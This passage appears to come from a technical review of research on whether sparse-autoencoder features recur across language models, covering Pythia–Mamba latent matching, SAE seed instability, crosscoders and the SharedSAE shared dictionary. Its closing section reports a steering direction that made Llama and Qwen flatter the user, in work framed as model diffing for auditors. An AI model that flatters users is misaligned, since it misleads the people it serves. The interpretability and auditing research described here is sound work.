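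They also take their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. More recently, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents can. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, as well as Cammarata's proposal that many neurons with several seemingly unrelated meanings in fact respond to related patterns.

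A neuron can thus be a useful unit within one model even if no other model has a copy of it, and a method that traces circuits through neurons does not require those neurons to match across models.

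## Matching sparse-autoencoder features between models

Two networks can hold the same features without having any matching neurons, so comparing the latents of their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is fairer than comparing their neurons. Wang and colleagues used SAEs to compare the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, partly because Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a transformer's feed-forward neurons.

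### A transformer compared with Mamba

The researchers used one SAE for each layer of each model, with 24,576 latents per SAE. They ran both models on the same million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each latent fired on each token. For each of Pythia's 294,912 latents, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent whose activations correlated most closely with it. Gurnee and colleagues had used the same correlation to match neurons, but also subtracted a baseline.

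The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74, whereas the two models' neurons hardly matched at all.

To find out how much of the shortfall was due to the architecture, the researchers matched the first Pythia with a second one, trained from a different seed and with its data in a different order. They also trained a second set of SAEs on the first Pythia and matched the two sets.

| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
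|---|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Two Pythias | SAE training and model seed | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | SAE training, model seed and architecture | 0.74 |

Subtracting each row from the one above it gives a rough estimate of how much each change lowers the correlation. A new model seed lowers it by 0.05, and a new architecture lowers it by another 0.02. The remaining gap of 0.19, from 0.81 to a perfect 1, appears even though both sets of SAEs were trained on the same model. So the SAEs' own randomness accounts for almost three quarters of the total shortfall of 0.26. Correlations don't strictly add up like this, but architecture clearly has the smallest effect of the three.

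Large gains and losses could cancel out in an average. To check, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia latent's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the second Pythia. The difference was between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90 per cent of latents, and close to zero for more than 60 per cent. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

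Mamba has an advantage in this comparison because it has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, and so twice as many latents to search for a good match. The reverse search, from Mamba to Pythia, lacks this advantage but gave even higher correlations. The researchers attribute that to Mamba's larger share of simple latents, so it doesn't settle how much the extra candidates helped.

The researchers repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, a recurrent model also trained on the Pile. Its correlations with Pythia were slightly lower than Mamba's. They suggest that SAE training or some unknown factor may be responsible, and don't conclude that RWKV is less similar to a transformer than Mamba is.

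Matched latents also tend to lie at similar relative depths. A latent in layer *l* of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match around layer 2*l* of Mamba's 24. The early stages take up slightly more of Mamba's depth, with its first five layers matching mainly Pythia's first two. This similarity in depth may not extend to models with less in common. In Wilam's comparison of two code-writing models, the concept neurons were most selective in very different layers.

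### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues inspected the matched pairs and found that those with a correlation close to 1 were mostly pairs of very simple latents, which fired on individual tokens such as a particular word, prefix, letter, digit or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers could not identify a meaning for most latents with correlations below about 0.2.

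They also gave GPT-4o the ten passages that most strongly activated each latent and asked it to rate the latent's complexity from 1 to 5. A latent for an opening bracket would get 1, and a latent for return statements in code would get 4. Simpler latents tended to match better, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia. Average correlations also fell from lower to higher layers, where complex features are more common.

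The researchers think that two complex latents may detect the same thing but differ in how strongly they respond to each example. Suppose two latents fire on the same two tokens in a long text and nowhere else. If one has activations of 3 and 1 and the other has 1 and 3, their correlation is only about 0.6. Latents for a single token have less room to differ in this way.

But a correlation of 0.6 could equally come from two latents that detect overlapping but different properties. The correlation therefore doesn't establish whether complex features recur less often or just less exactly.

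Simple latents also raise the average but don't show much about what the models have in common. Every language model receives each token's identity as input, so an SAE can find a latent for a token even if the model hasn't computed anything. A match between latents for return statements is better evidence of similar processing, because each model has to work out that a piece of code is a return statement.

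The comparison with the second Pythia partly corrects for this. Complexity lowers a latent's correlation in both the second Pythia and Mamba, so taking the difference between the two correlations removes much of complexity's effect. But if the change of architecture mainly affects complex features, the many simple latents would make the average difference smaller.

### Comparing the geometry of paired dictionaries

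Correlated activations show that two latents respond to the same text, but not whether the models organise their features similarly. For instance, the directions for March and April might be close together in one model and far apart in the other. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for such differences between pairs of transformers.

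Because separately trained models have different coordinate systems, the researchers compared the dictionaries indirectly:

1. They ran both models on the same text and paired each latent in one dictionary with its most correlated latent in the other.
2. They discarded pairs that seemed unreliable or uninformative.
3. They put the latents' directions into two tables, *X* and *Y*, so that row *i* of each table belonged to pair *i*.
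4. They compared the tables with two measures that do not change when either space is rotated.
5. They repeated the comparison with randomly paired latents.

The first measure is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It reduces each table to its main directions of variation, then looks for a weighted sum of columns in one table that correlates as closely as possible with a weighted sum of columns in the other:

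$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

It then looks for further weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The final score is the average of the highest correlations. The second measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), calculates the distance between every two latents in the same model:

$$D_{ij}(X)=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

It does the same for *Y* and checks whether the two sets of distances have a similar ranking. The score is higher if March is closer to April than to anger in both models.

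| Models | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | About 50% | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 2 and 3 | 10–30% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 |

Random pairings scored below 0.01 for both Gemma comparisons, so the similarity depends on pairing the right latents. But the first row is weak evidence for universality, because an instruction-tuned model starts from the original model's weights. Middle layers generally had the highest scores. A model's first layer never had a statistically significant similarity to any layer of the other model.

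RSA scores were much lower, at 0.25 for the first pair in the table and 0.195 for the second, though still far above the scores for random pairings. SVCCA allows each space to be stretched as well as rotated, whereas RSA is sensitive to stretching. The paired dictionaries therefore line up fairly well after rotation and stretching, but the distances between features within each dictionary agree only weakly.

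The results also depend heavily on which pairs the researchers kept. They removed pairs whose strongest activations were on punctuation, spaces or padding, and required the others to share at least one word among their top five tokens. They also removed cases where several latents had the same partner, which raised the Pythia score in the table from 0.03 to 0.35.

In a separate test, Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs trained from different seeds on a one-layer model trained on children's stories. Removing pairs of features that responded to full stops or padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while filtering by seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the increase depended on which pairs they removed. They suspect that many of the removed features had no true counterpart and that the method had forced them into bad pairs.

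Filtering alone cannot explain the high scores, because random pairings of the latents still score poorly. But the result applies only to the pairs kept after filtering, typically about a fifth. The researchers claim only that parts of the feature spaces are similar.

Some of these parts have a recognisable subject. In the middle layers of the two Pythia models, 24 paired latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. For countries, the scores were 0.72 and 0.14. But between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, countries scored only 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs. Small groups of latents get fairly high scores by chance, so each score has to be compared with the shuffled one.

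All these models are transformers, and each comparison is between models in the same family. The results extend Wang's by showing that matched latents can have similar arrangements, but they don't show whether this also holds across architectures.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

Both studies treat an SAE's latents as a reasonable guide to the model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

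The researchers first trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feed-forward part of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs described the same space, so they could compare directions directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total similarity, once using the encoder directions, which detect each latent, and once using the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

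Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

The most serious objection to using SAEs as evidence for universality is that the hypothesis is about features of models, but the experiments compare the dictionaries that SAEs learn. If two dictionaries for the same activations share fewer than half of their latents, neither can be a complete list of the features the model uses. Each latent depends partly on the SAE training run that produced it.

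Training more SAEs may not give a complete list of features. The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the curve that best fitted the data levelled off above zero. The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

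On this view, comparing Pythia and Mamba shows which patterns SAEs tend to extract from activations on similar text. It may reveal very little about whether the models use the same categories to represent the world. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activations, but not a universal list of features.

Wang's results show a milder version of the problem, since the average correlation drops from 1 to 0.81 between two sets of SAEs on one model. The two studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, searched every layer and let several latents share the same best match. An average correlation of 0.81 is therefore compatible with only 42 per cent of latents passing a strict test.

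Their SAEs were also of a more stable kind. They used ReLU with a penalty on total activation, while most SAEs in the later study were TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest entries for each token. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU design, and earlier work on smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. With TopK, overlap fell as *k* or the number of latents increased, and rose with longer training.

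SAE randomness is also more likely to hide a similarity between two models than to create one. If each dictionary captures a somewhat different selection of features, some real matches will go undetected. The objection therefore weakens claims that a feature is missing from a model more than claims that it recurs.

### Which latents reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. They counted a latent as present in another SAE if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

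This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these SAEs had half as many latents as the Pythia SAEs in that study and were trained on a different part of the network, and the comparison did not require their encoders to match. No single percentage describes how reproducible SAEs are in general.

The stable latents, which reappeared at least 95 per cent of the time, contributed much more to the model than the unstable ones. Removing some of them from the SAE's reconstruction raised prediction error considerably. Removing unstable latents raised it only modestly, even though the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their firing less often.

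Unstable latents also tended to detect more superficial patterns. GPT-2's text was the same for both groups, but the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of the descriptions for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. GPT-5 could predict from the description alone whether a latent was stable, with an accuracy of 0.88.

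This seems at odds with Wang's finding that the simplest latents match best. The discrepancy may arise partly because the stable group also includes many latents for single words, while the unstable group contains more for word fragments and formatting. The measures also differ, since variation in a complex latent's strength lowers its correlation but need not change its direction. Wang and colleagues did find that complexity mattered less when they compared two sets of SAEs on one model than when they compared models. None of this fully explains why latents for punctuation marks and word endings matched so well in their experiment, so the relationship between simplicity and recurrence is still unclear.

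The unstable latents have something in common across seeds even when they don't match individually. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they are concentrated in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, and that the part found with one seed closely resembles the part found with another. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular directions. Another SAE might use these three instead, written in terms of the first set:

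$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right)$$

These directions are also perpendicular and cover exactly the same region, but the two SAEs divide it differently. None has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the first set, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all three as unmatched.

Stable latents usually have real counterparts, so matches above the threshold are less arbitrary. In a crowded region, a latent might have a neighbour that is close enough to match even if its true counterpart is missing. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for this by correlating the activations of matched latents in Pythia-70M. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

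Isolated latents were the least stable, although the researchers had expected them to be the most stable. The best single predictor of whether a latent would reappear was its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. By combining this with five other simple statistics, they could rank a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time, without training a second SAE.

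The predictor itself carried over to one model unchanged but needed adjustment for another. When fitted on Pythia-70M, it worked almost as well on Pythia-160M as a predictor fitted on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2 small it scored 41 per cent, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics it uses varied 142 times as much as in Pythia-70M. After the researchers rescaled the statistics for GPT-2 small, the score rose to 77 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a predictor fitted on that model.

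### The effects of sparsity and more data

The reproducibility of an SAE's dictionary can depend heavily on *k*, the number of latents the SAE may use at once. In Lim's experiment, 64 per cent of latents were stable across three seeds when *k* was 64, 56 per cent when it was 128, and 3 per cent when it was 256. Most latents never fired when *k* was 256, but even among those that did, only about 16 per cent were stable.

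Experiments with artificial data suggest that the fault can lie with the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on data generated from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with *k* set to 20, but only 23.4 per cent of the same features with *k* set to 50.

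More training data also makes latents more stable. At a *k* of 64, Lim and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the latents they could classify were stable after 50 million tokens, and 76 per cent after a billion. They trained every seed on the data in the same order, which probably made the dictionaries easier to match.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. For two kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the shares were:

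| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. The SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well after 25 million training tokens as after 500 million, so good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary's latents have stopped changing.

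These percentages measure agreement with a larger training run, not between seeds. The runs may even have started from the same weights, because in two of the three matched pairs that the researchers print, the features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually find the same latents as one trained on all of it, provided that training reaches the best possible solution and that every best solution contains the same latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to different runs settling into different local optima, which violates the first condition. Gerasimov's reproducible regions suggest that the second condition also fails, because an SAE can divide some regions in several equally good ways, an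 ambiguity that extra data alone would not remove.

### Interpretable latents in random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs also produce interpretable latents when trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. According to Lan and colleagues, these latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, but tended to detect simple things such as single tokens instead of abstract concepts.

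Each token's identity is still in the residual stream even if the layers are random. Text is also sparse, in that any particular word is absent from most passages. Some interpretable latents may therefore reflect the text alone.

The result matters for universality because text could also produce matching latents in two models this way. Lan and colleagues tested for this by comparing SAEs from the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs from a version whose weights were random, except in the layer that turns tokens into vectors. Only about 1 per cent of latent pairs passed their filters, and the geometric similarity was very low even between corresponding layers. They concluded that their method detects structure the trained models learned.

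The contrast with the random model is smaller than it first appears. The main experiments kept 10 to 30 per cent of pairs, but they used SAEs from other groups with far more training, 8 billion tokens in the case of Pythia. The researchers trained the SAEs for the random model themselves, on 100 million tokens. Comparisons between similar SAEs on the trained Pythia kept only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs, which is the fairer baseline for the random model's 1 per cent. There is still a clear difference from the random model, as two of these Pythia SAEs that differed only in seed had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 between corresponding layers.

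The test also compares a random model with a trained one. Comparing two random models, ideally a random Pythia with a random Mamba, would better show how much of the similarity comes from the text. If their latents also had an average correlation of around 0.7, Wang's result would mostly reflect the shared text and tokenizer. A much lower correlation would make training the more likely cause.

### Which conclusions about universality survive

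Wang's comparison still supports the claim that, in small models trained on the same text, changing the architecture affects an SAE's latents little more than changing the seed does. SAE randomness cannot easily explain this, and text and complexity affect both sides of the comparison. But the claim is only about latents, so if most matches come from the text, it would hold even for models that had not learned similar computations.

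These matches do not show that transformers and Mamba share most of their features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rare features SAEs miss may differ more between architectures. The best matches also tend to be between latents that even a random network might produce. Matches between complex latents are stronger evidence, but their correlations are middling.

A missing match also doesn't show that Mamba lacks one of Pythia's features. A researcher would first have to show that the unmatched latent reappears reliably across dictionaries for Pythia, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for latents in GPT-2, and then fail to find it in several dictionaries for Mamba.

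Similarity between whole regions of activation space is a weaker form of universality and is easier to reconcile with unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found this similarity across SAEs for one model, and Lan and colleagues found a comparable result for selected latents in related transformers. Neither study compared models with different architectures.

The matches between Pythia and Mamba are better evidence that the method carries over than interpretability scores are, since SAEs trained on random networks also score well. The matches suggest that SAEs find largely the same features in both architectures, but they do not show whether the models use those features. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's recurrence across dictionaries does not validate its meaning, and Wang and colleagues matched latents only by when they fired. To show that a matched pair has the same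 function, researchers would have to change both latents and compare the effects on the two models' predictions.

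## One feature dictionary shared by several models

Matching latents between models is difficult partly because even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents. Researchers can instead train one dictionary for several models at once, so that latent 500, for example, has to describe the same thing in all of them. They could then label each latent once and reuse the label for every model.

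### Crosscoders and shared dictionaries for vision models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a form of SAE that reads several layers or several models together. For each token, a crosscoder adds up contributions from all the models to get one list of latent strengths, then rebuilds each model's activations from that list:

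$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{enc}\,a^m(x)+b_{enc}\Big),\qquad \hat a^m(x)=W^m_{dec}\,f(x)+b^m_{dec}$$

Here *a<sup>m</sup>(x)* is the activation of model *m*. Each model has its own matrices, so the models' activations can have different dimensions and unrelated coordinate systems. If a latent helps reconstruct only one model's activations, its decoder vector for the other model should shrink towards zero. Comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors therefore shows which latents the models share.

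The researchers trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, and the two shared nearly all the rest, as expected for two versions of one model. In a comparison of three model sizes, one group of latents covered the early layers of all three models and another covered their later layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared a group and the smallest had a separate one. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary.

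Joint dictionaries for unrelated models first appeared in vision. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. At each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model turned that model's activations on a batch of images into a code, and each of the three decoders had to rebuild its own model's activations from that code. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents fired equally often in all three models. Others fired only in DINOv2, including some that responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point.

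Only 23 to 38 per cent of the joint latents closely resembled a latent in an SAE trained on one of the models alone. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But their baseline was random vectors, and two ordinary SAEs would also learn some different latents, so some of the difference may come from SAE training itself.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) imposes a stricter form of sharing on DINO and on the image and text parts of CLIP. The method adds up the three models' latent strengths and keeps only the latents with the highest totals, so the same latents are available to every model. It also trains each model's code to rebuild the other models' activations. On the paper's measure of concept alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, SPARC scored 0.80 and the universal SAE scored 0.22. Some of that advantage comes from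 the design, because SPARC doesn't allow the models to use different latents for the same input.

After training, a crosscoder still needs activations from all its models for every input. So does SPARC, because it chooses latents based on the total across models. A universal SAE needs activations only from the model being studied.

### How SharedSAE works

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, combine SPARC's common choice of latents with the ability to run on one model. They trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents on four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The models come from different developers and use different tokenizers. For each piece of text, training works as follows:

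1. An alignment program finds short stretches that every tokenizer can reproduce exactly. If one tokenizer has "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9", the program extends the shorter stretch until the texts match. It then takes each model's activation at the last token of the stretch. In 93 per cent of cases, the stretch is a single token in every model.
2. Each model's own encoder turns its activation into a list of latent strengths, *a<sub>m</sub>*.
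3. The program divides each list by its overall size, adds the lists together and selects the 128 latents with the highest totals. The researchers call each model's contribution a vote.
4. In a random half of cases, the program skips step 3 and selects the 128 strongest latents from one randomly chosen model.
5. Each model's own decoder rebuilds its activation from the selected latents. It must also rebuild that activation from every other model's latent strengths, after a rescaling that corrects for differences in size.

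For *N* models, the set of selected latents *I* is therefore

$$I=\begin{cases}\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{N} a_m/\lVert a_m\rVert\Big) & \text{with probability } \tfrac12\\[4pt] \mathrm{TopK}(a_u),\ u \text{ chosen at random} & \text{with probability } \tfrac12\end{cases}$$

and training minimises the average error of two kinds of reconstruction:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_m \mathrm{err}(x_m,\hat x_m)+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\ne m'}\mathrm{err}(x_{m'},\hat x_{m\to m'})$$

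The first sum covers each model's reconstruction from its own code, and the second covers reconstruction from another model's code. A small extra term, omitted here, keeps latents from going unused.

Step 3 divides by size so that models with large activations don't dominate the selection. Suppose there are only three latents and the program selects two. Model A's strengths are (300, 400, 0) and model B's are (0, 0.6, 0.8). The raw totals are 300, 400.6 and 0.8, so the program would select the first two latents and omit B's strongest one. After division, A's strengths become (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B's stay the same. The totals are now 0.6, 1.4 and 0.8, so the program selects the last two. The real models' typical activation sizes differ even more, spanning three orders of magnitude. When Ognev and colleagues left out the division, Gemma contributed 93 per cent of the total.

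Step 4 prepares the dictionary for use with one model. If training always used all the models together to select latents, no encoder would have to learn to select them well by itself.

### How well one dictionary fits four models

The researchers also trained a separate SAE for each model and adapted the universal SAE and SPARC to language models. The table shows how each system performs when only one model runs. "Variance explained" measures how accurately the system rebuilds activations. "Prediction recovered" is 1 if the model predicts text as well from the rebuilt activations as from the originals, and 0 if the rebuilt activations work no better than an average activation. The last column gives the typical correlation between a latent's strengths in two models.

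| | Variance explained | Prediction recovered | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.43, matched afterwards |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 | 0.00 |

The shared dictionary explains 96.6 per cent as much variance as the separate SAEs, and its correlations are 1.8 times as high as those from matching the separate SAEs afterwards. Of the 128 latents selected independently for each model on a token, an average of 59 are common to all four models, and those 59 alone explain 0.725 of the variance.

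The zeros for the other two systems make them look worse than they are. In SPARC, Gemma uses only about a quarter of the dictionary, and within that quarter its correlations with the other models are around 0.75. The zero comes from thousands of rarely used latents in the rest of the dictionary. The correlations for both systems also come from shorter training runs than the results in the other columns.

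The average of 0.43 for separate SAEs is far below the 0.74 that Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba, even though the four models here are all transformers. Randomness in SAE training doesn't seem to explain the gap, because two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds had a typical correlation of 0.77, close to Wang's 0.81 for two sets of features on Pythia. A more likely reason is that Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text with the same tokenizer. The two studies used different kinds of SAE and searched different numbers of layers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Wang's models were unusually easy to match.

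### How much of the agreement comes from training

SharedSAE's training directly rewards agreement between models, so high correlations are not independent evidence that the models already had the same features. SPARC's typical correlation is 0.94 when latents are selected jointly for all the models, slightly higher than SharedSAE's 0.90. It collapses when latents are selected separately for each model, which shows how much joint selection can inflate the score.

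Ognev and colleagues therefore treat the results for single models as the main test. When they removed the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, the typical correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and one model's code could explain almost none of the variance in another's activations. The correlation was 0.79 on text like the dictionary's training data and 0.72 on Wikipedia text that was not used to train it.

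So the training creates some of the alignment, but the models' activations on the same text must also have more than a little in common, or one model's code could not explain about 75 per cent of another's variance. A plain linear map between the activations of two models did worse on all twelve ordered pairs. However, as with latents matched afterwards, some of what the activations have in common may be just the identity of the current token.

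Only 24 of the 32,768 latents respond in just one model, 21 of them in Gemma. This is weaker evidence, because training discourages latents that do little to help rebuild the other models. The dictionary may therefore leave out features found in only one model.

### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

A stronger test is to add a new model after the dictionary has been trained without it. Ognev and colleagues leave everything belonging to the original models unchanged, align the new model's activations with the stored text positions, and train only an encoder and decoder for the new model. For half of this training, the original models' activations determine which latents are used. For the other half, the new model's activations alone determine them.

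The models in SharedSAE share only part of a dictionary, which is a numbered list of latents and any labels that researchers have given them. They don't share a set of directions, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. A new model still needs a translation into the list, which the researchers fit on about four million text positions. This takes around an hour on one graphics processor, so the shared list mainly saves labelling work rather than training time.

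They first left out each of the four original models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and attached the missing one. Used alone, the attached models reached an average of 98 per cent of the reconstruction quality of their own SAEs. This figure is somewhat high because those SAEs score lower than the fully trained ones in the table above. Against the fully trained SAEs, the average would be about 95 per cent.

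Qwen3.5-2B is a harder case because it is a hybrid that relies mostly on Gated DeltaNet, and the dictionary had been trained only on ordinary transformers. It reached 97 per cent of its own SAE's quality when used without the original models. It reached only 43 per cent if the original models had selected the latents throughout its training, because the new encoder had learned how strong each selected latent should be but had not been trained to select them. Both versions worked well when the original models selected the latents, so a test that kept those models running would have missed the failure.

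Ognev and colleagues compared this method with two cheaper ones. Bruno Puri and colleagues proposed a linear map from the new model's activations to those of a model that already has a labelled dictionary. Rui Wu and Tong Che proposed training only a decoder, which rebuilds the new model's activations from codes that other models produce. In these experiments, which used the SharedSAE team's own versions of both, the proportions of a dedicated SAE's quality were:

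| Method | Gemma-3, left out and then attached | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98% | 97% |
| New decoder only | 80% | 88% |
| Linear map to Qwen3 | 69% | 67% |

The decoder-only method has the further drawback that it can't encode the new model's activations, so the original models have to keep running.

The linear map loses the most information, but it is the most direct test of whether a trained dictionary carries over because it uses Qwen3's encoder and decoder unchanged. The latent strengths it produced for Qwen3.5 had a typical correlation of 0.76 with those in the other original models, compared with 0.78 for the new encoder. An old dictionary may identify many of the right latents in a new model after a simple translation, even if it misses a third of the variance that a dedicated SAE would explain.

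Two more models reached slightly over 100 per cent of their own SAEs' quality. One was an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model already in the dictionary, so its success is unsurprising. The other, Hunyuan-1.8B, is a transformer from a developer with no model in the original group. Six latents with known meanings, such as praise and expressions of uncertainty, fired in similar contexts in all three newly attached models (these two and Qwen3.5).

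This is good evidence that a labelled list of latents can carry over from transformers to a hybrid. But a quarter of Qwen3.5's blocks still use ordinary attention, and like the transformers, it has a residual stream that the method can read. A model without a residual stream, or a diffusion language model, would be a harder test.

### Shared labels and different effects

A researcher can reuse a latent's label in a new model only if the latent fires on the same kind of text there. Using the latent to control the new model also requires it to have the same effect on the output, and the evidence for this is considerably weaker.

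Ognev and colleagues gave each of 90 latents four labels, one written from each model's strongest examples. For 88 latents, all four labels described the same concept. The researchers had chosen most of these latents because they were widely used and correlated well between models, so a random sample would probably do worse. In a test on 100 latents that were not chosen for agreement, only 17 per cent of the shared labels were very clear in at least one model. Those labels had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four models. Separate SAEs had a similar shortage of clear labels.

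For the causal test, the researchers added a latent's direction to each model's activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The typical overlap between two models was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This understates the similarity because the comparison counts only identical words. For example, a latent for layers of rock promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

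The researchers also scored how clearly each latent detects something in the input and how clearly it affects the output. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. Each score measures only how strongly a latent plays a role, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the latent does the same thing in two models.

The researchers also ran a more practical test on twelve latents, called steering, in which they added each latent's direction while the models were writing. Latents for topics such as geology, and one for text in capital letters, moved all four models towards the expected kind of writing. Latents that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not have the expected effect at any strength. Stronger steering also made the writing less coherent. A label that carries over can therefore help someone monitor a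 new model, but they would have to test any intervention again.

All these models have around one or two billion parameters, and the dictionary was trained only on English educational web pages. Most results come from a single depth, about 85 per cent of the way through each model. Some languages may be harder to include, because the alignment program's few failures were mostly in scripts such as Khmer, where some tokenizers split single characters into several pieces.

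### Looking for what models do not share

A new model's unfamiliar features may matter more to an auditor than the shared ones. Researchers can look for them by comparing two models' internals, which is called model diffing. They had mostly used it to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, but Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended it to separately trained models of 8 and 20 billion parameters.

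An ordinary crosscoder is poorly suited to finding concepts exclusive to one model, because a latent that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some latents for each model and fixed their decoder directions for the other model at zero. On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. For real models, they set the reserved share to 5 per cent before training, so that figure doesn't measure how much the models differ.

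They first checked that the shared part of the dictionary was meaningful by translating a steering direction from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B. The direction made Llama flatter the user and did not closely match any single latent. They found the shared latents most similar to it in Llama and took a weighted average of those latents' directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in a very similar way. The steering direction, another kind of artefact, carried over between two developers' models without any training on examples of flattery from Qwen.

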